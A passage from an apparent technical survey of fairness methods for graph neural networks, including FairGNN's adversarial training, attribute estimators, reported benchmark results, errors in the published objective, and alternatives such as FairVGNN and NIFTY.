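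This did little harm in Dai and Wang's tests. They measured the final gaps on the true s, and FairGNN's ΔSP was about 1 point or less on all three datasets. But the counterexample shows that a small gap on ŝ does not guarantee a small gap on s in other data. The independence condition can be tested on nodes with a known s that the estimator did not train on. The test compares, within each true group, the estimator's accuracy on people the classifier labels positive with its accuracy on those it labels negative. A large difference means that independence fails.

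### When attributes are not missing at random

Dai and Wang hid attributes at random, but real people may withhold them for reasons connected to their group or their outcome. Lina and Silva (2023), in *Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes*, study how far the measured gap can be from the true one in that case. They show that the true gap exceeds the measured one by the most when the estimator assigns the wrong group to people in the favoured group with positive outcomes and people in the other group with negative outcomes. In the counterexample above, 30 of the 40 mistakes are of this kind.

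They then tested an ordinary GCN estimator under three patterns of missing data: random, concentrated on those damaging cases, and concentrated on nodes with few connections. The GCN underestimated the correlation between s and the labels most when attributes were missing from nodes with few connections, and mainly when fewer than half of all attributes were known. The largest discrepancy was 433%, on NBA with 20% of attributes known. This pattern of missing data could arise without tampering, since people with few connections might be less likely to complete their profiles.

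Lina and Silva's remedy, BFtS ("Better Fair than Sorry"), trains the estimator to fit the known attributes and to fill in the missing ones with values that are easier for the adversary to predict. The classifier therefore trains against something close to the worst-case assignment of the missing attributes that the known ones allow.

With 30% of attributes known, BFtS had a lower ΔSP than FairGNN on all six standard datasets. ΔSP ranged from 8.3 to 19.1 points for the plain GCN, from 1.2 to 7.9 for FairGNN and from 1.1 to 6.7 for BFtS. The difference between FairGNN and BFtS was 3 points on German and at most 1.2 points on the other five datasets. So training with an estimator that is badly wrong about the bias in the data can still remove most of the ΔSP.

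BFtS can also run with no known attributes. Its estimator then trains on the task labels, since in the worst case the disadvantaged group is the one with the worse outcomes. On Pokec-z this gave a ΔSP of 5.1 points, compared with 4.1 when 30% of the attributes were known. But the estimated groups are close to a prediction of the label, so making them indistinguishable can also remove information the classifier needs. On Pokec-n, the F1 score fell from 73% to 70%.

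### FairGLite: weighting people by confidence

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, keep an estimator but rely on it less where it is unsure. Their method, FairGLite, first trains an attention-based GNN on the known attributes and then freezes it. It uses the guesses to divide the nodes into groups A and B. A learned mask multiplies each entry of a node's representation, and training adjusts the masks until the two groups look alike. The measure of difference is a weighted maximum mean discrepancy:

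$$\mathcal{L}_F = \sum_{i,i' \in A} \alpha_i \alpha_{i'}\, k(\tilde{h}_i, \tilde{h}_{i'}) + \sum_{j,j' \in B} \beta_j \beta_{j'}\, k(\tilde{h}_j, \tilde{h}_{j'}) - 2\sum_{i \in A,\, j \in B} \alpha_i \beta_j\, k(\tilde{h}_i, \tilde{h}_j).$$

Here h̃ is a masked representation and k scores the similarity of two vectors. The loss is small when people are as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own. The weights α and β are the estimator's confidence in each person's group, scaled to sum to 1 within each group. Other terms penalise covariance between the representations and s, and preserve the information needed to predict labels and reconstruct edges.

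On Credit, FairGLite cut ΔSP from the plain GCN's 11.7 points to 3.5, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.3%. On Pokec-z, ΔSP fell from 7.5 to 3.1 and accuracy from 69.9% to 67.1%. FairGNN reached a ΔSP of 3.8 there with 68.9% accuracy, so FairGLite's advantage in ΔSP is small. Results for a baseline depend heavily on who tunes it. On Credit, for example, Wang and colleagues found that FairGNN did not reduce ΔSP (12.3 points), whereas Lina and Silva found that it cut ΔSP from 12.1 to 5.6.

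The setting is also much easier than Dai and Wang's. Wang and colleagues hide the attributes of only 40% of the training and validation nodes, which leaves about 28,000 known in Pokec-z. They argue that advantaged people disclose their attributes more readily, but they hide attributes at random, so the experiments do not test whether FairGLite works when disclosure is uneven. Confidence weighting gives the least protection to people who are atypical of their group, and it does not help when the estimator assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate.

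### FairINV: searching for the worst split

FairINV, from Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One Fits All*, does not try to recover any particular attribute. It looks for ways of dividing people on which an ordinary model performs unevenly, in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary GNN on the task labels.
2. Train another network to split the nodes into two groups so that the ordinary GNN fits the groups as unevenly as possible. The measure is how sharply each group's loss would change if the model's outputs were all scaled up or down. Repeat this to get three different splits.
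3. Train a new GNN whose loss is similar across all the groups found.

The objective in the last step is

$$\min\; \mathrm{Var}\big(\{\mathcal{L}_g\}\big) + \alpha\, \mathrm{Mean}\big(\{\mathcal{L}_g\}\big),$$

where L_g is the classification loss in group g and α sets the importance of overall accuracy. Equal loss does not guarantee statistical parity when base rates differ.

Since the search does not target one attribute, a single trained model might be fairer on several. Zhu and colleagues tested this by measuring ΔSP for different attributes of the same model, with mixed results:

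| Dataset | Attribute | ΔSP, plain GCN | ΔSP, FairINV |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Gender | 36.3 | 0.8 |
| German | Age | 20.2 | 0.5 |
| Bail | Race | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| Bail | Gender | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Pokec-z | Region | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Pokec-z | Age | 33.1 | 27.5 |
| Pokec-n | Region | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Pokec-n | Age | 40.1 | 40.1 |

FairINV's striking results on German probably come from approving nearly everyone, as FairSIN's did on Credit. Its F1 score on German is 82.4%, the same as that of a classifier that calls every client a good risk. On Pokec-n, FairINV left the 40-point age gap unchanged, though it was by far the model's largest gap. Zhu and colleagues blame the crude division of age at its median. Searching for the worst split does not reliably find the split that matters to a regulator.

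FairINV's losses never use s, but Zhu and colleagues added s to the node attributes to match the other methods in their comparison. Their results therefore do not show how FairINV performs when s is absent from the data.

### Grad2Fair: weighting the mistakes

Grad2Fair, by Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, uses neither known nor guessed attributes. It relies on the idea that when a model discriminates, its mistakes differ between groups. The first stage makes a model more biased on purpose: after some ordinary training, the model continues to train only on the half of the nodes it predicts most confidently, which reinforces any shortcuts it has learned. For every training node u that this model misclassifies, Grad2Fair computes how steeply the loss changes with the node's attributes, and rescales the result to a number k_u between 0 and 1. The second stage trains a fresh GNN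 in which each misclassified node has the weight

$$w_u = 1 + \lambda k_u,$$

and every other node has a weight of 1. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction.

The evidence for the underlying idea comes mostly from synthetic graphs. Across seven graphs with increasing bias, the difference between the two groups' average gradients had a 0.93 correlation with ΔSP. On Pokec-z, however, the groups' gradients overlapped completely, and the first stage only widened the difference between their averages from 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

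With a GCN, Grad2Fair cut ΔSP on Credit from 11.9 to 4.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.6 across runs, and accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.0%. On Pokec-n, ΔSP fell from 2.8 to 0.9 and accuracy from 68.6% to 67.2%. Zhu and colleagues left out the first stage on both datasets because they found the method worked better without it. The remaining stage simply gives more weight to errors and needs little more computation than ordinary training. FairGKD, which also works without sensitive attributes, trains a student model to imitate a fairer teacher.

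### Comparing the results

All of these methods have results on Pokec-n with a GCN:

| Method | Sensitive attributes used in training | ΔSP, plain GCN | ΔSP, method | Performance, plain GCN → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGNN | 200 nodes | 9.6 | 0.8 | Accuracy 70.5 → 70.1 |
| BFtS | 30% of nodes | 11.1 | 1.9 | F1 75 → 73 |
| BFtS | None | 11.1 | 4.3 | F1 75 → 70 |
| FairGLite | 60% of training and validation nodes | 8.4 | 2.3 | Accuracy 68.9 → 68.9 |
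| FairINV | As an input, not in the loss | 2.8 | 1.2 | AUC 73.9 → 73.6 |
| Grad2Fair | None | 2.8 | 0.9 | Accuracy 68.6 → 67.2 |

The plain GCN's gap ranges from 2.8 to 11.1 points, a wider range than that of the methods' final gaps. Both plain GCNs with a gap of 2.8 have one layer, while those in the FairGNN and BFtS experiments have two, and a second round of averaging strengthens the regional signal. Grad2Fair therefore reduced the gap by less in reaching a ΔSP of 0.9 than FairGNN did in reaching 0.8, since FairGNN started from a gap more than three times as large.

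Even a method that trains without s needs it to test for fairness. Suppose an organisation knows s for 200 people, split about 130 to 70 like the users of Pokec-z, and half of each group receives a positive prediction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 15 percentage points either way, too wide to tell FairGNN's gap of about 1 point from the plain GCN's 10. With 3,000 known attributes, it still extends nearly 4 points. Dai and Wang could measure small gaps because they limited known attributes to 200 only in training. Their validation and test sets contain 25% and 50% of the nodes that have both a label and a sensitive attribute. An organisation that trains with a few hundred attributes should therefore plan to collect several thousand more to check the result.

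## Training against an adversary: the FairGNN procedure

Once every node has a known or estimated value of s, FairGNN can train its GNN against an adversary, a technique borrowed from work on tabular data.

### From tabular data to graphs

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) applied this idea to tabular data about people. An encoder turns each person's attributes into a vector. One network predicts the label from that vector, another reconstructs the original attributes, and an adversary predicts s. The encoder is trained to make the first two networks accurate and the adversary inaccurate. Without the first two, the encoder could make the adversary fail by giving everyone the same vector. Edwards and Storkey called the method ALFR (adversarial learned fair representations) and intended the vectors for reuse with any later classifier.

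Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, moved the adversary from the representation to the output. For statistical parity it sees only the prediction, and for equalised odds it also sees the true label. They update the predictor's weights W by descending along

$$\nabla_W L_P - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P - \alpha\,\nabla_W L_A,$$

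where L_P is the prediction loss and L_A is the adversary's loss. The last term pushes the adversary's loss up. The middle term removes any part of the ordinary learning step that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that learning the task doesn't help the adversary by accident.

One of their tests shows how such a method can do more than delete s. The inputs were a person's group r (0 or 1) and a noisy measurement u that tends to be higher in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression scored people by roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. With the adversary, the score became 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the group difference in u, which would have remained if they had only dropped r.

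Bose and Hamilton (2019) applied the approach to graphs. Dai and colleagues describe this method as training node embeddings to predict edges while an MLP adversary tries to recover s. It uses no node attributes and no GNN, and it needs the sensitive attribute of every node. FairGNN also trains an adversary on the representations, but its encoder is a GNN that also learns the task, and its estimator fills in missing sensitive attributes.

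### The parts and their losses

FairGNN has three networks and four losses. The GNN classifier produces a final representation h for each node, and a linear layer with weights w turns it into a score ŷ = σ(h·w), where σ is the sigmoid function that maps any number to a probability. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes V_L:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\frac{1}{|V_L|}\sum_{v\in V_L}\big[y_v\log\hat{y}_v+(1-y_v)\log(1-\hat{y}_v)\big].$$

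The estimator has the loss L_E from the previous section.

The adversary f_A reads h and outputs the probability that the node belongs to group 1. It trains on every node, with ŝ standing in for s where s is unknown. Its cross-entropy, written here as L_adv, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\mathbb{E}_{h\mid\hat{s}=1}\big[\log f_A(h)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{h\mid\hat{s}=0}\big[\log(1-f_A(h))\big].$$

The last loss is the covariance constraint, also computed over every node:

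$$\mathcal{L}_R = |\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{s},\hat{y})| = \big|\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{s}-\mathbb{E}\hat{s})(\hat{y}-\mathbb{E}\hat{y})\big]\big|.$$

The joint objective combines them into one quantity:

$$J = \mathcal{L}_C-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_R+\mathcal{L}_E.$$

Training minimises J over the classifier weights θ_G and estimator weights θ_E, and maximises it over the adversary weights θ_A. The constant α sets the strength of the covariance constraint, and β sets that of the adversary. Because J contains the term −βL_adv, θ_A is trained to make the adversary as accurate as possible, while θ_G is trained to make it as inaccurate as possible.

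In practice the training loop runs as follows:

1. Train the estimator alone on the nodes whose s is known.
2. Compute ŝ for all other nodes and keep the true s for the known ones.
3. Run the GNN on the whole graph to get h and ŷ for every node.
4. Update the adversary to lower L_adv, with h held fixed.
5. Update the GNN to lower L_C + αL_R − βL_adv, with the adversary held fixed.
6. Update the estimator, preferably on L_E alone, for the reason given in the previous section.
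7. Return to step 2 until the losses settle.

Dai and Wang write steps 4 to 6 as a single optimisation of the joint objective with Adam, a standard gradient method. The split into separate steps follows Edwards and Storkey, who alternate between training the adversary and training the other networks. Edwards and Storkey call this a heuristic, since nobody can train the adversary to its optimum after every change in the encoder, and they don't prove that it converges.

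### Two traps for anyone reimplementing it

The objective above differs from the printed one in a way that matters. Dai and Wang define their adversarial term L_A without the minus signs, as the adversary's log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \mathbb{E}_{h\mid\hat{s}=1}\big[\log f_A(h)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{h\mid\hat{s}=0}\big[\log(1-f_A(h))\big].$$

They then write −βL_A in the joint objective. Taken literally, this would train the adversary to be wrong and the GNN to help it predict the group correctly. The adversary could also raise its own objective without limit by assigning near-zero probability to the correct group. The objective works only if L_A is the cross-entropy. In a survey, Dai and colleagues, who include the same two authors, describe the term as generally the cross-entropy of the adversary's predictions.

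The confusion arises because FairGNN's equations take the loss from one consistent convention and the sign from another. Edwards and Storkey use the negative of the cross-entropy and add it to the encoder's loss with a plus sign. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) follows them and points out the sign. The survey uses the cross-entropy with a minus sign. Training the adversary with the GNN frozen can reveal the mistake, since the adversary's accuracy should go up.

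The other trap concerns the weights. In the joint objective, α multiplies the covariance constraint and β multiplies the adversary. In their study of how sensitive the results are to these weights, Dai and Wang describe them the other way round. Sorting their reported settings by what each number must mean gives this:

| Experiment | Printed α | Printed β | Adversary weight | Covariance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
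| Main results, FairGCN | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Main results, FairGAT | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Varying the number of known attributes, FairGAT | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Recommended range, FairGAT on Pokec-z | 0.001–0.01 | 5–20 | 0.001–0.01 | 5–20 |

The two middle rows are the same setting with the letters swapped. The command that Dai and Wang publish with their code sets alpha to 100 for a GCN on Pokec-z, which agrees with the objective. Putting the recommended ranges straight into the printed objective would give the adversary a weight of 5 to 20, although the largest weight in the search was 1. Dai and Wang's longer journal version, *Learning Fair Graph Neural Networks with Limited and Private Sensitive Attribute Information*, repeats both the printed objective and the swap.

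Even when correctly labelled, the recommended range doesn't cover the settings used for the main results. The covariance weight of 100 for FairGCN is the largest value in the search grid, so a larger one might have done better. Searching both weights separately for each encoder and dataset is safest.

### Why the game ends with identical groups

The proof that adversarial training removes s adapts an argument from the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks. Write p₁(h) for the distribution of representations among nodes with ŝ = 1 and p₀(h) for the distribution among nodes with ŝ = 0. Hold the GNN fixed and let the adversary be any function at all. It maximises

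$$V = \int \big[p_1(h)\log f_A(h)+p_0(h)\log(1-f_A(h))\big]\,dh.$$

The adversary can choose f_A(h) separately for each h. The expression p₁ log f + p₀ log(1 − f) has the derivative p₁/f − p₀/(1 − f), which is zero at

$$f_A^*(h)=\frac{p_1(h)}{p_1(h)+p_0(h)}.$$

Now let m = (p₁ + p₀)/2 be the average of the two distributions, so that f* = p₁/(2m) and 1 − f* = p₀/(2m). Substituting these gives the best value the adversary can reach against this GNN:

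$$V^* = \mathbb{E}_{p_1}\Big[\log\frac{p_1}{2m}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\Big[\log\frac{p_0}{2m}\Big] = -\log 4+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|m) = -\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_1\|p_0).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the two KL terms. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p₁ and p₀ are the same distribution. The GNN is trained to minimize V*, which reaches its minimum of −log 4 exactly when the two estimated groups have the same distribution of representations. The best adversary then outputs 1/2 for every node. Equal distributions also imply statistical parity between the true groups, given the two conditions on the estimator from the previous section.

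The proof covers only the adversarial term. In the joint objective, the classification loss favors keeping information about s whenever it helps predict the label, so for any finite β, training can end with the groups still different. The proof also assumes that the adversary is optimal against the current GNN. In practice, the adversary takes only about one training step each time the GNN changes, and Elazar and Goldberg's text experiments, described earlier, showed how much a fresh probe can recover after such an adversary's accuracy has fallen to chance.

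Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for their method, assuming that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. They say that most neural networks don't satisfy this assumption.

### What a linear adversary can enforce

The adversary in FairGNN's experiments is a linear classifier, f_A(h) = σ(a·h + b), so we can state exactly when the GNN defeats it. The adversary's cross-entropy, averaged over nodes, is convex in a and b. If the adversary ignores h (a = 0) and outputs the overall share of group 1, the gradient of its loss with respect to a is −Cov(ŝ, h). When that covariance is zero, this constant prediction already minimizes the loss, because the loss is convex. The linear adversary therefore does no better than chance if and only if the two groups have the same average representation.

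This is a much weaker condition than identical distributions. Zhang and colleagues note the same limit for an adversary that uses linear regression, which guarantees only that the prediction has no linear relationship with the sensitive attribute.

For a node with estimated group ŝ, the gradient of the adversarial term moves the embedding h in the direction (f_A(h) − ŝ)a. Members of group 1 therefore all move against the vector a, and members of group 0 all move along it. This can shift the two groups' embeddings so that they overlap, but it cannot directly give the two distributions the same shape.

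A linear adversary has some justification, because FairGNN's classifier is also linear in h. Edwards and Storkey proved that a classifier's ΔSP is at most the largest gap that any rule in the adversary's family produces, so if no linear cut-off separated the groups, FairGNN's own cut-off wouldn't either. But the adversary minimises cross-entropy rather than searching for the cut-off with the largest gap, and cross-entropy can stay at chance level while a large gap remains.

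### The covariance constraint and its blind spot

Dai and Wang add the covariance constraint because adversarial training is unstable and can leave the classifier discriminatory if it fails to converge. The constraint avoids this source of instability because it doesn't require training a second network against the classifier. Earlier work on linear classifiers limited the covariance between s and each person's distance from the decision boundary. A GNN's decision boundary is hard to compute, so FairGNN uses the predicted score instead of the distance.

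If ŝ is 0 or 1, π is the share of group 1, and m₁ and m₀ are the two groups' average scores, the constraint reduces to

$$\mathcal{L}_R=\pi(1-\pi)\,|m_1-m_0|.$$

On Pokec-z, π(1 − π) is about 0.23, so a difference of 0.10 between the groups' average scores gives a covariance penalty of only 0.023 before weighting, compared with a classification loss of 0.69 for a model that predicts 0.5 for every node. This helps explain why the search range for the covariance weight is 1 to 100, while the adversary's weight goes no higher than 1.

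The covariance constraint is limited because it compares the groups' average scores, while ΔSP compares the shares of people above a threshold. Suppose everyone in group 1 scores 0.45, while half of group 0 scores 0.2 and the other half 0.7. Both averages are 0.45, so the covariance is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, nobody in group 1 gets a positive prediction and half of group 0 does, so ΔSP is 50 percentage points. Dai and Wang prove only that statistical parity implies zero covariance under the independence condition, not the converse.

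A linear adversary also nearly misses this case. Suppose h is a single number, the score before the sigmoid. It is −0.20 for everyone in group 1. In group 0 it is −1.39 for half and 0.85 for the other half, an average of −0.27. The group averages differ by only 0.07, while the two values in group 0 are more than 2 apart, so a linear adversary gains almost nothing by using h. An adversary with one hidden layer could learn that −0.20 means group 1 and any other value means group 0, which would identify everyone correctly.

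The two penalties are therefore more similar than they look. At its optimum, the linear adversary equalises the groups' average score before the sigmoid, and the covariance constraint equalises the average after it. When scores have a similar spread in both groups, equal averages give nearly equal positive rates, which may be why the combination works on the Pokec graphs. When the spreads differ, the two groups' score distributions and ΔSP at the threshold that will be used are worth checking. Replacing the linear adversary with a small MLP, as Bose and Hamilton did on their embeddings, in principle removes the remaining differences between the distributions, but makes the adversarial training harder to balance.

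### The original results

Dai and Wang compared FairGNN with plain GNNs and with the older adversarial methods. In their tables, ALFR is Edwards and Storkey's method, Debias is Zhang and colleagues', and FCGE is Bose and Hamilton's. ALFR and Debias ignore the edges, but the versions marked "-e" also receive DeepWalk embeddings of each node's position. Each figure is the average of five runs, with accuracy in percent and the gaps in percentage points.

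| Method | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔSP / ΔEO | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n ΔSP / ΔEO | NBA accuracy | NBA ΔSP / ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.2 | 9.9 / 9.1 | 70.5 | 9.6 / 12.8 | 71.2 | 7.9 / 17.8 |
| GAT | 70.4 | 9.1 / 8.4 | 70.3 | 9.4 / 12.0 | 71.9 | 10.2 / 15.9 |
| ALFR | 65.4 | 2.8 / 1.1 | 63.1 | 3.05 / 3.9 | 64.3 | 2.3 / 3.2 |
| ALFR-e | 68.0 | 5.8 / 2.8 | 66.2 | 4.1 / 4.6 | 66.0 | 4.7 / 4.7 |
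| Debias | 65.2 | 1.9 / 1.9 | 62.6 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 63.1 | 2.5 / 3.1 |
| Debias-e | 67.5 | 4.7 / 3.0 | 65.6 | 3.6 / 4.4 | 65.6 | 5.3 / 3.1 |
| FCGE | 65.9 | 3.1 / 1.7 | 64.8 | 4.1 / 5.5 | 66.0 | 2.9 / 3.0 |
| FairGCN | 70.0 | 0.9 / 1.7 | 70.1 | 0.8 / 1.1 | 71.1 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| FairGAT | 70.1 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 70.0 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 71.5 | 0.7 / 0.7 |

On Pokec-z, FairGCN removes about nine tenths of the plain GCN's ΔSP and loses 0.2 points of accuracy, which is less than the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs (0.3). The pattern repeats on the other two datasets and with the GAT backbone. Dai and Wang suggest that FairGAT has slightly smaller gaps than FairGCN because attention can learn to give less weight to the edges that carry bias, though the difference is within one standard deviation in most cases. FairGAT's ΔSP on Pokec-z also stayed low, with a marginal loss of accuracy, as the number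 of labelled users rose from 500 to 2,000.

The comparison with the older methods is less informative than it looks, partly because none of them uses a GNN. On Pokec-z, ALFR and Debias have almost the same accuracy as the plain MLP from Dai and Wang's motivating experiment (65.3%), so most of FairGNN's lead of nearly 5 points comes from using the graph. The older methods also have less information about s. ALFR's adversary trains on the 200 known attributes, whereas FairGNN's trains on estimates for everyone. A more direct test would have put the adversary of Zhang and colleagues on the output of the same GCN and given it the same estimates.

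In the baselines, adding graph information through DeepWalk embeddings raised accuracy by 1.7 to 3.1 points but also increased ΔSP in every case, even when training included an adversary meant to reduce it.

The NBA figures look too good. The test set has so few overseas players that predictions unrelated to nationality would still produce an average ΔSP of about 6 points if half of them were positive. FairGCN's average is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Part of the explanation may be that neither fairness penalty needs labels, so both act on every node in the graph, including the test players. That can't account for the ΔEO of 1.2, which depends on test labels not used in training. Whatever the explanation, these figures are weak evidence of the gap on players outside the dataset.

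### Removing a term, or overweighting it

To see what each penalty contributes, Dai and Wang trained one version without the adversary and another without the covariance constraint, retuning the weights for each. On Pokec-z, both versions had a much lower ΔSP than a plain GNN but a much higher one than the full method. Dai and Wang report similar results on the other datasets.

Their explanation is that the adversary regularises the representations while the constraint regularises the predictions. Since both terms mostly equalise averages, it is also plausible that each penalty harms the classifier when its weight is too high, so two moderate penalties reach a lower gap than one heavy one. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that a re-implementation with only one of the two terms is weaker than FairGNN.

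With FairGAT on Pokec-z, classification performance hardly changed when the adversary's weight was at most 0.01 and the covariance weight at most 20, but it fell quickly above those values. Raising the covariance weight reduced ΔSP throughout, while raising the adversary's weight reduced ΔSP at first and then increased it. Dai and Wang attribute the increase to the difficulty of optimising the GNN when the adversarial term dominates. A high ΔSP can therefore mean that the adversary's weight is either too low or too high, so someone tuning FairGNN should try both larger and smaller values.

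### How instability shows, and what to do about it

*Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024) argues that unstable convergence and vanishing gradients make adversarial methods on graphs unreliable and sometimes counterproductive. Results can also vary widely between runs. When *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) re-evaluated FairGNN, the method had a gap of 3.29 points with a standard deviation of 2.95, so a single run could have looked almost perfectly fair or no better than many untreated models.

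Fairlearn, an open-source library, implements the method of Zhang and colleagues, and its user guide *Adversarial Mitigation* includes an example of a failed run. With near-default settings on the Adult census data, the trained model put 98% of women and 48% of men in the same income class, a ΔSP of 49 points, compared with 18.9 for Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network. After tuning, Fairlearn's gap fell to 12.7 points at 80% accuracy, still well above the example's 3-point threshold for stopping early.

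The gradient that the adversary passes back to each node's representation h is proportional to the adversary's error, f_A(h) − ŝ, and to its weight vector a. The gradient therefore nearly vanishes when the adversary is almost always right, because the error is close to zero. If the adversary has learned nothing, a is close to zero or points in an arbitrary direction, so the gradient is tiny or uninformative. Edwards and Storkey identified keeping the adversary good, but not too good, as the central difficulty.

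It helps to know what losing looks like in the training log. If L_adv is averaged over nodes, an adversary that can't find s has a loss equal to the entropy of the group shares. That is about 0.65 on Pokec-z, where 65% of users belong to the larger region, and 0.69 when the groups are equal. The usual remedies, including those in AllenNLP's *adversarial bias mitigator*, a module from a language-processing library, match up with what the log shows:

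| What the log shows | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone gets the same prediction and ΔSP is close to zero | The classifier has collapsed | Lower the adversary's weight. Track the rate of positive predictions: Fairlearn accepts an early stop only between 1% and 99% |
| The adversary's loss is far below chance and ΔSP doesn't move | The adversary is too strong | Pause its updates while its accuracy is above about 90% (Edwards and Storkey) |
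| The adversary's loss is at chance but a fresh probe recovers s | The adversary is too weak or lags behind the GNN | Raise its learning rate (AllenNLP), give it extra steps or a hidden layer, or pause the GNN while the adversary's accuracy is below about 60% (Edwards and Storkey) |
| The losses swing widely or grow without limit | The steps are too large | Use a low, decaying learning rate for both networks and raise the adversary's weight gradually (Fairlearn) |

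Some of these thresholds need adjusting to the data. On Pokec-z, an adversary that always predicts the larger region is right 65% of the time, so a 60% limit on plain accuracy would never pause the GNN. Balanced accuracy is the better trigger. The band of 1% to 99% is too wide for imbalanced data such as Credit, where a classifier can approve 90% of the people it should refuse and still stay within the band.

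AllenNLP also advises starting the adversary with small weights, so that the predictor doesn't adapt to an adversary that is still poor early in training. FairGNN stabilises training with its pretrained estimator, soft labels and covariance constraint. It lacks the projection term of Zhang and colleagues, which could be added to step 5 of the training loop without other changes.

The notes with Dai and Wang's code ask users to install version 0.4.3 of DGL, the graph-learning library it depends on, and warn that a different version can change the results a lot. A useful check before tuning anything is to run the published FairGCN settings on Pokec-z with several seeds and see whether ΔSP is near 1 point at about 70% accuracy.

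## Alternatives to the adversary: masking, counterfactual and message-passing constraints

Because FairGNN's adversary is hard to keep in balance with the encoder, several later methods place the fairness constraint elsewhere. Some change the attributes that enter the network, one penalises any change in the output when the sensitive attribute s changes, and others alter how the network combines neighbours' vectors. Not all of them avoid adversarial training, and unlike FairGNN, four of them need s for every person when the model is in use.

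### FairVGNN: hiding attributes

The simplest defence is to delete every attribute that correlates with s, but on a graph this misses attributes whose correlation grows during propagation. For example, an attribute that differs between the groups by 0.2 standard deviations has a correlation with s of about 0.1, which a filter on the raw data would probably let through. After one average over ten neighbours, nine of them from the person's own group, the difference grows to 0.5 standard deviations and the correlation to about 0.25.

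Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, therefore choose what to hide by its effect after propagation. Their method, FairVGNN, learns a mask m with one number between 0 and 1 for each attribute and multiplies every node's attributes by it:

$$\tilde{x}_v = m \odot x_v.$$

An adversary f_A then tries to predict s from the representation h_v that the encoder computes from the masked attributes. Besides the classification loss, the mask and the encoder minimise

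$$\sum_v \big(f_A(h_v)-\tfrac12\big)^2+\alpha\,\lVert m-\mathbf{1}\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the adversary's output towards one half, and the second discourages masking more than necessary. FairVGNN also limits the encoder's first-layer weights for each attribute in proportion to the mask, so that large weights can't restore what the mask has shrunk. The method needs s in training but not at prediction. It still uses an adversary, so it has the balancing problems described in the previous section.

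Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, compare FairVGNN with a plain GCN on three datasets. On German, FairVGNN cut ΔSP from 35.2 to 1.7 points, while accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.3%. On Bail, ΔSP fell only from 7.4 to 6.5. On Credit, it fell from 12.9 to 5.0, but the standard deviation across runs was 5.2. FairVGNN's accuracy of 78.0% and F1 of 87.1% on Credit are also close to those of a classifier that approves everyone, which fits the high false positive rate that Ye and colleagues measured.

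### NIFTY: comparing a graph with its flipped copy

NIFTY is the method for which Agarwal and colleagues built the German, Bail and Credit graphs. It treats s as an ordinary input attribute and makes a second copy of the graph in which s has the opposite value, with some random changes to other attributes and edges. The encoder processes both copies, and training rewards similar results. Leaving aside a small extra network that NIFTY applies before the comparison, the objective is

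$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_C+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_v\big[1-\cos(z_v,\tilde z_v)\big],$$

where z_v and z̃_v are the node's representations in the two copies, N is the number of nodes and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way.

NIFTY's other component is weight normalisation. Flipping s changes one entry of a node's attribute vector by 1. A layer with weight matrix W can stretch that change by at most the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, its spectral norm ‖W‖. With common activations such as ReLU, which never enlarge a difference, the change after K layers is at most

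$$\lVert z_v-\tilde z_v\rVert \le \prod_{k=1}^{K}\lVert W_k\rVert.$$

W_k is the matrix that the k-th layer applies to the node's own vector. Dividing each matrix by its norm stops the network from amplifying the change.

NIFTY's guarantee covers only the effect of flipping s, which leaves a person's job, income and friends as they were, although these may be strong proxies for s. A model that gives the s column no weight passes NIFTY's test perfectly and can still have any ΔSP. Consistent with this, NIFTY lowered ΔSP on Credit only from 12.9 to 11.7 points in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues. It did better on Bail, from 7.4 to 2.4, but accuracy dropped from 84.6% to 74.2%. With a GAT encoder on Pokec-z, *FairGAT* (Kose and Shen, 2023) reports a ΔSP of 4.2 for NIFTY and 3.6 for the untreated model, a difference well within the variation between runs.

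NIFTY uses the sensitive attribute s in training to make the flipped copy. The trained model also takes s as an input, so it needs a value at prediction time. If the copies agree closely, filling in the same value for everyone should change the predictions little. Comparing the predictions under both values would test this.

### FairSIN: adding information instead of removing it

Masking an attribute discards whatever it contributes to the prediction along with its information about s. FairSIN, which Yang, Liu and colleagues published in 2024, adds information that cancels the group signal instead. The added vector approximates the average attributes of a node's neighbours from the other group:

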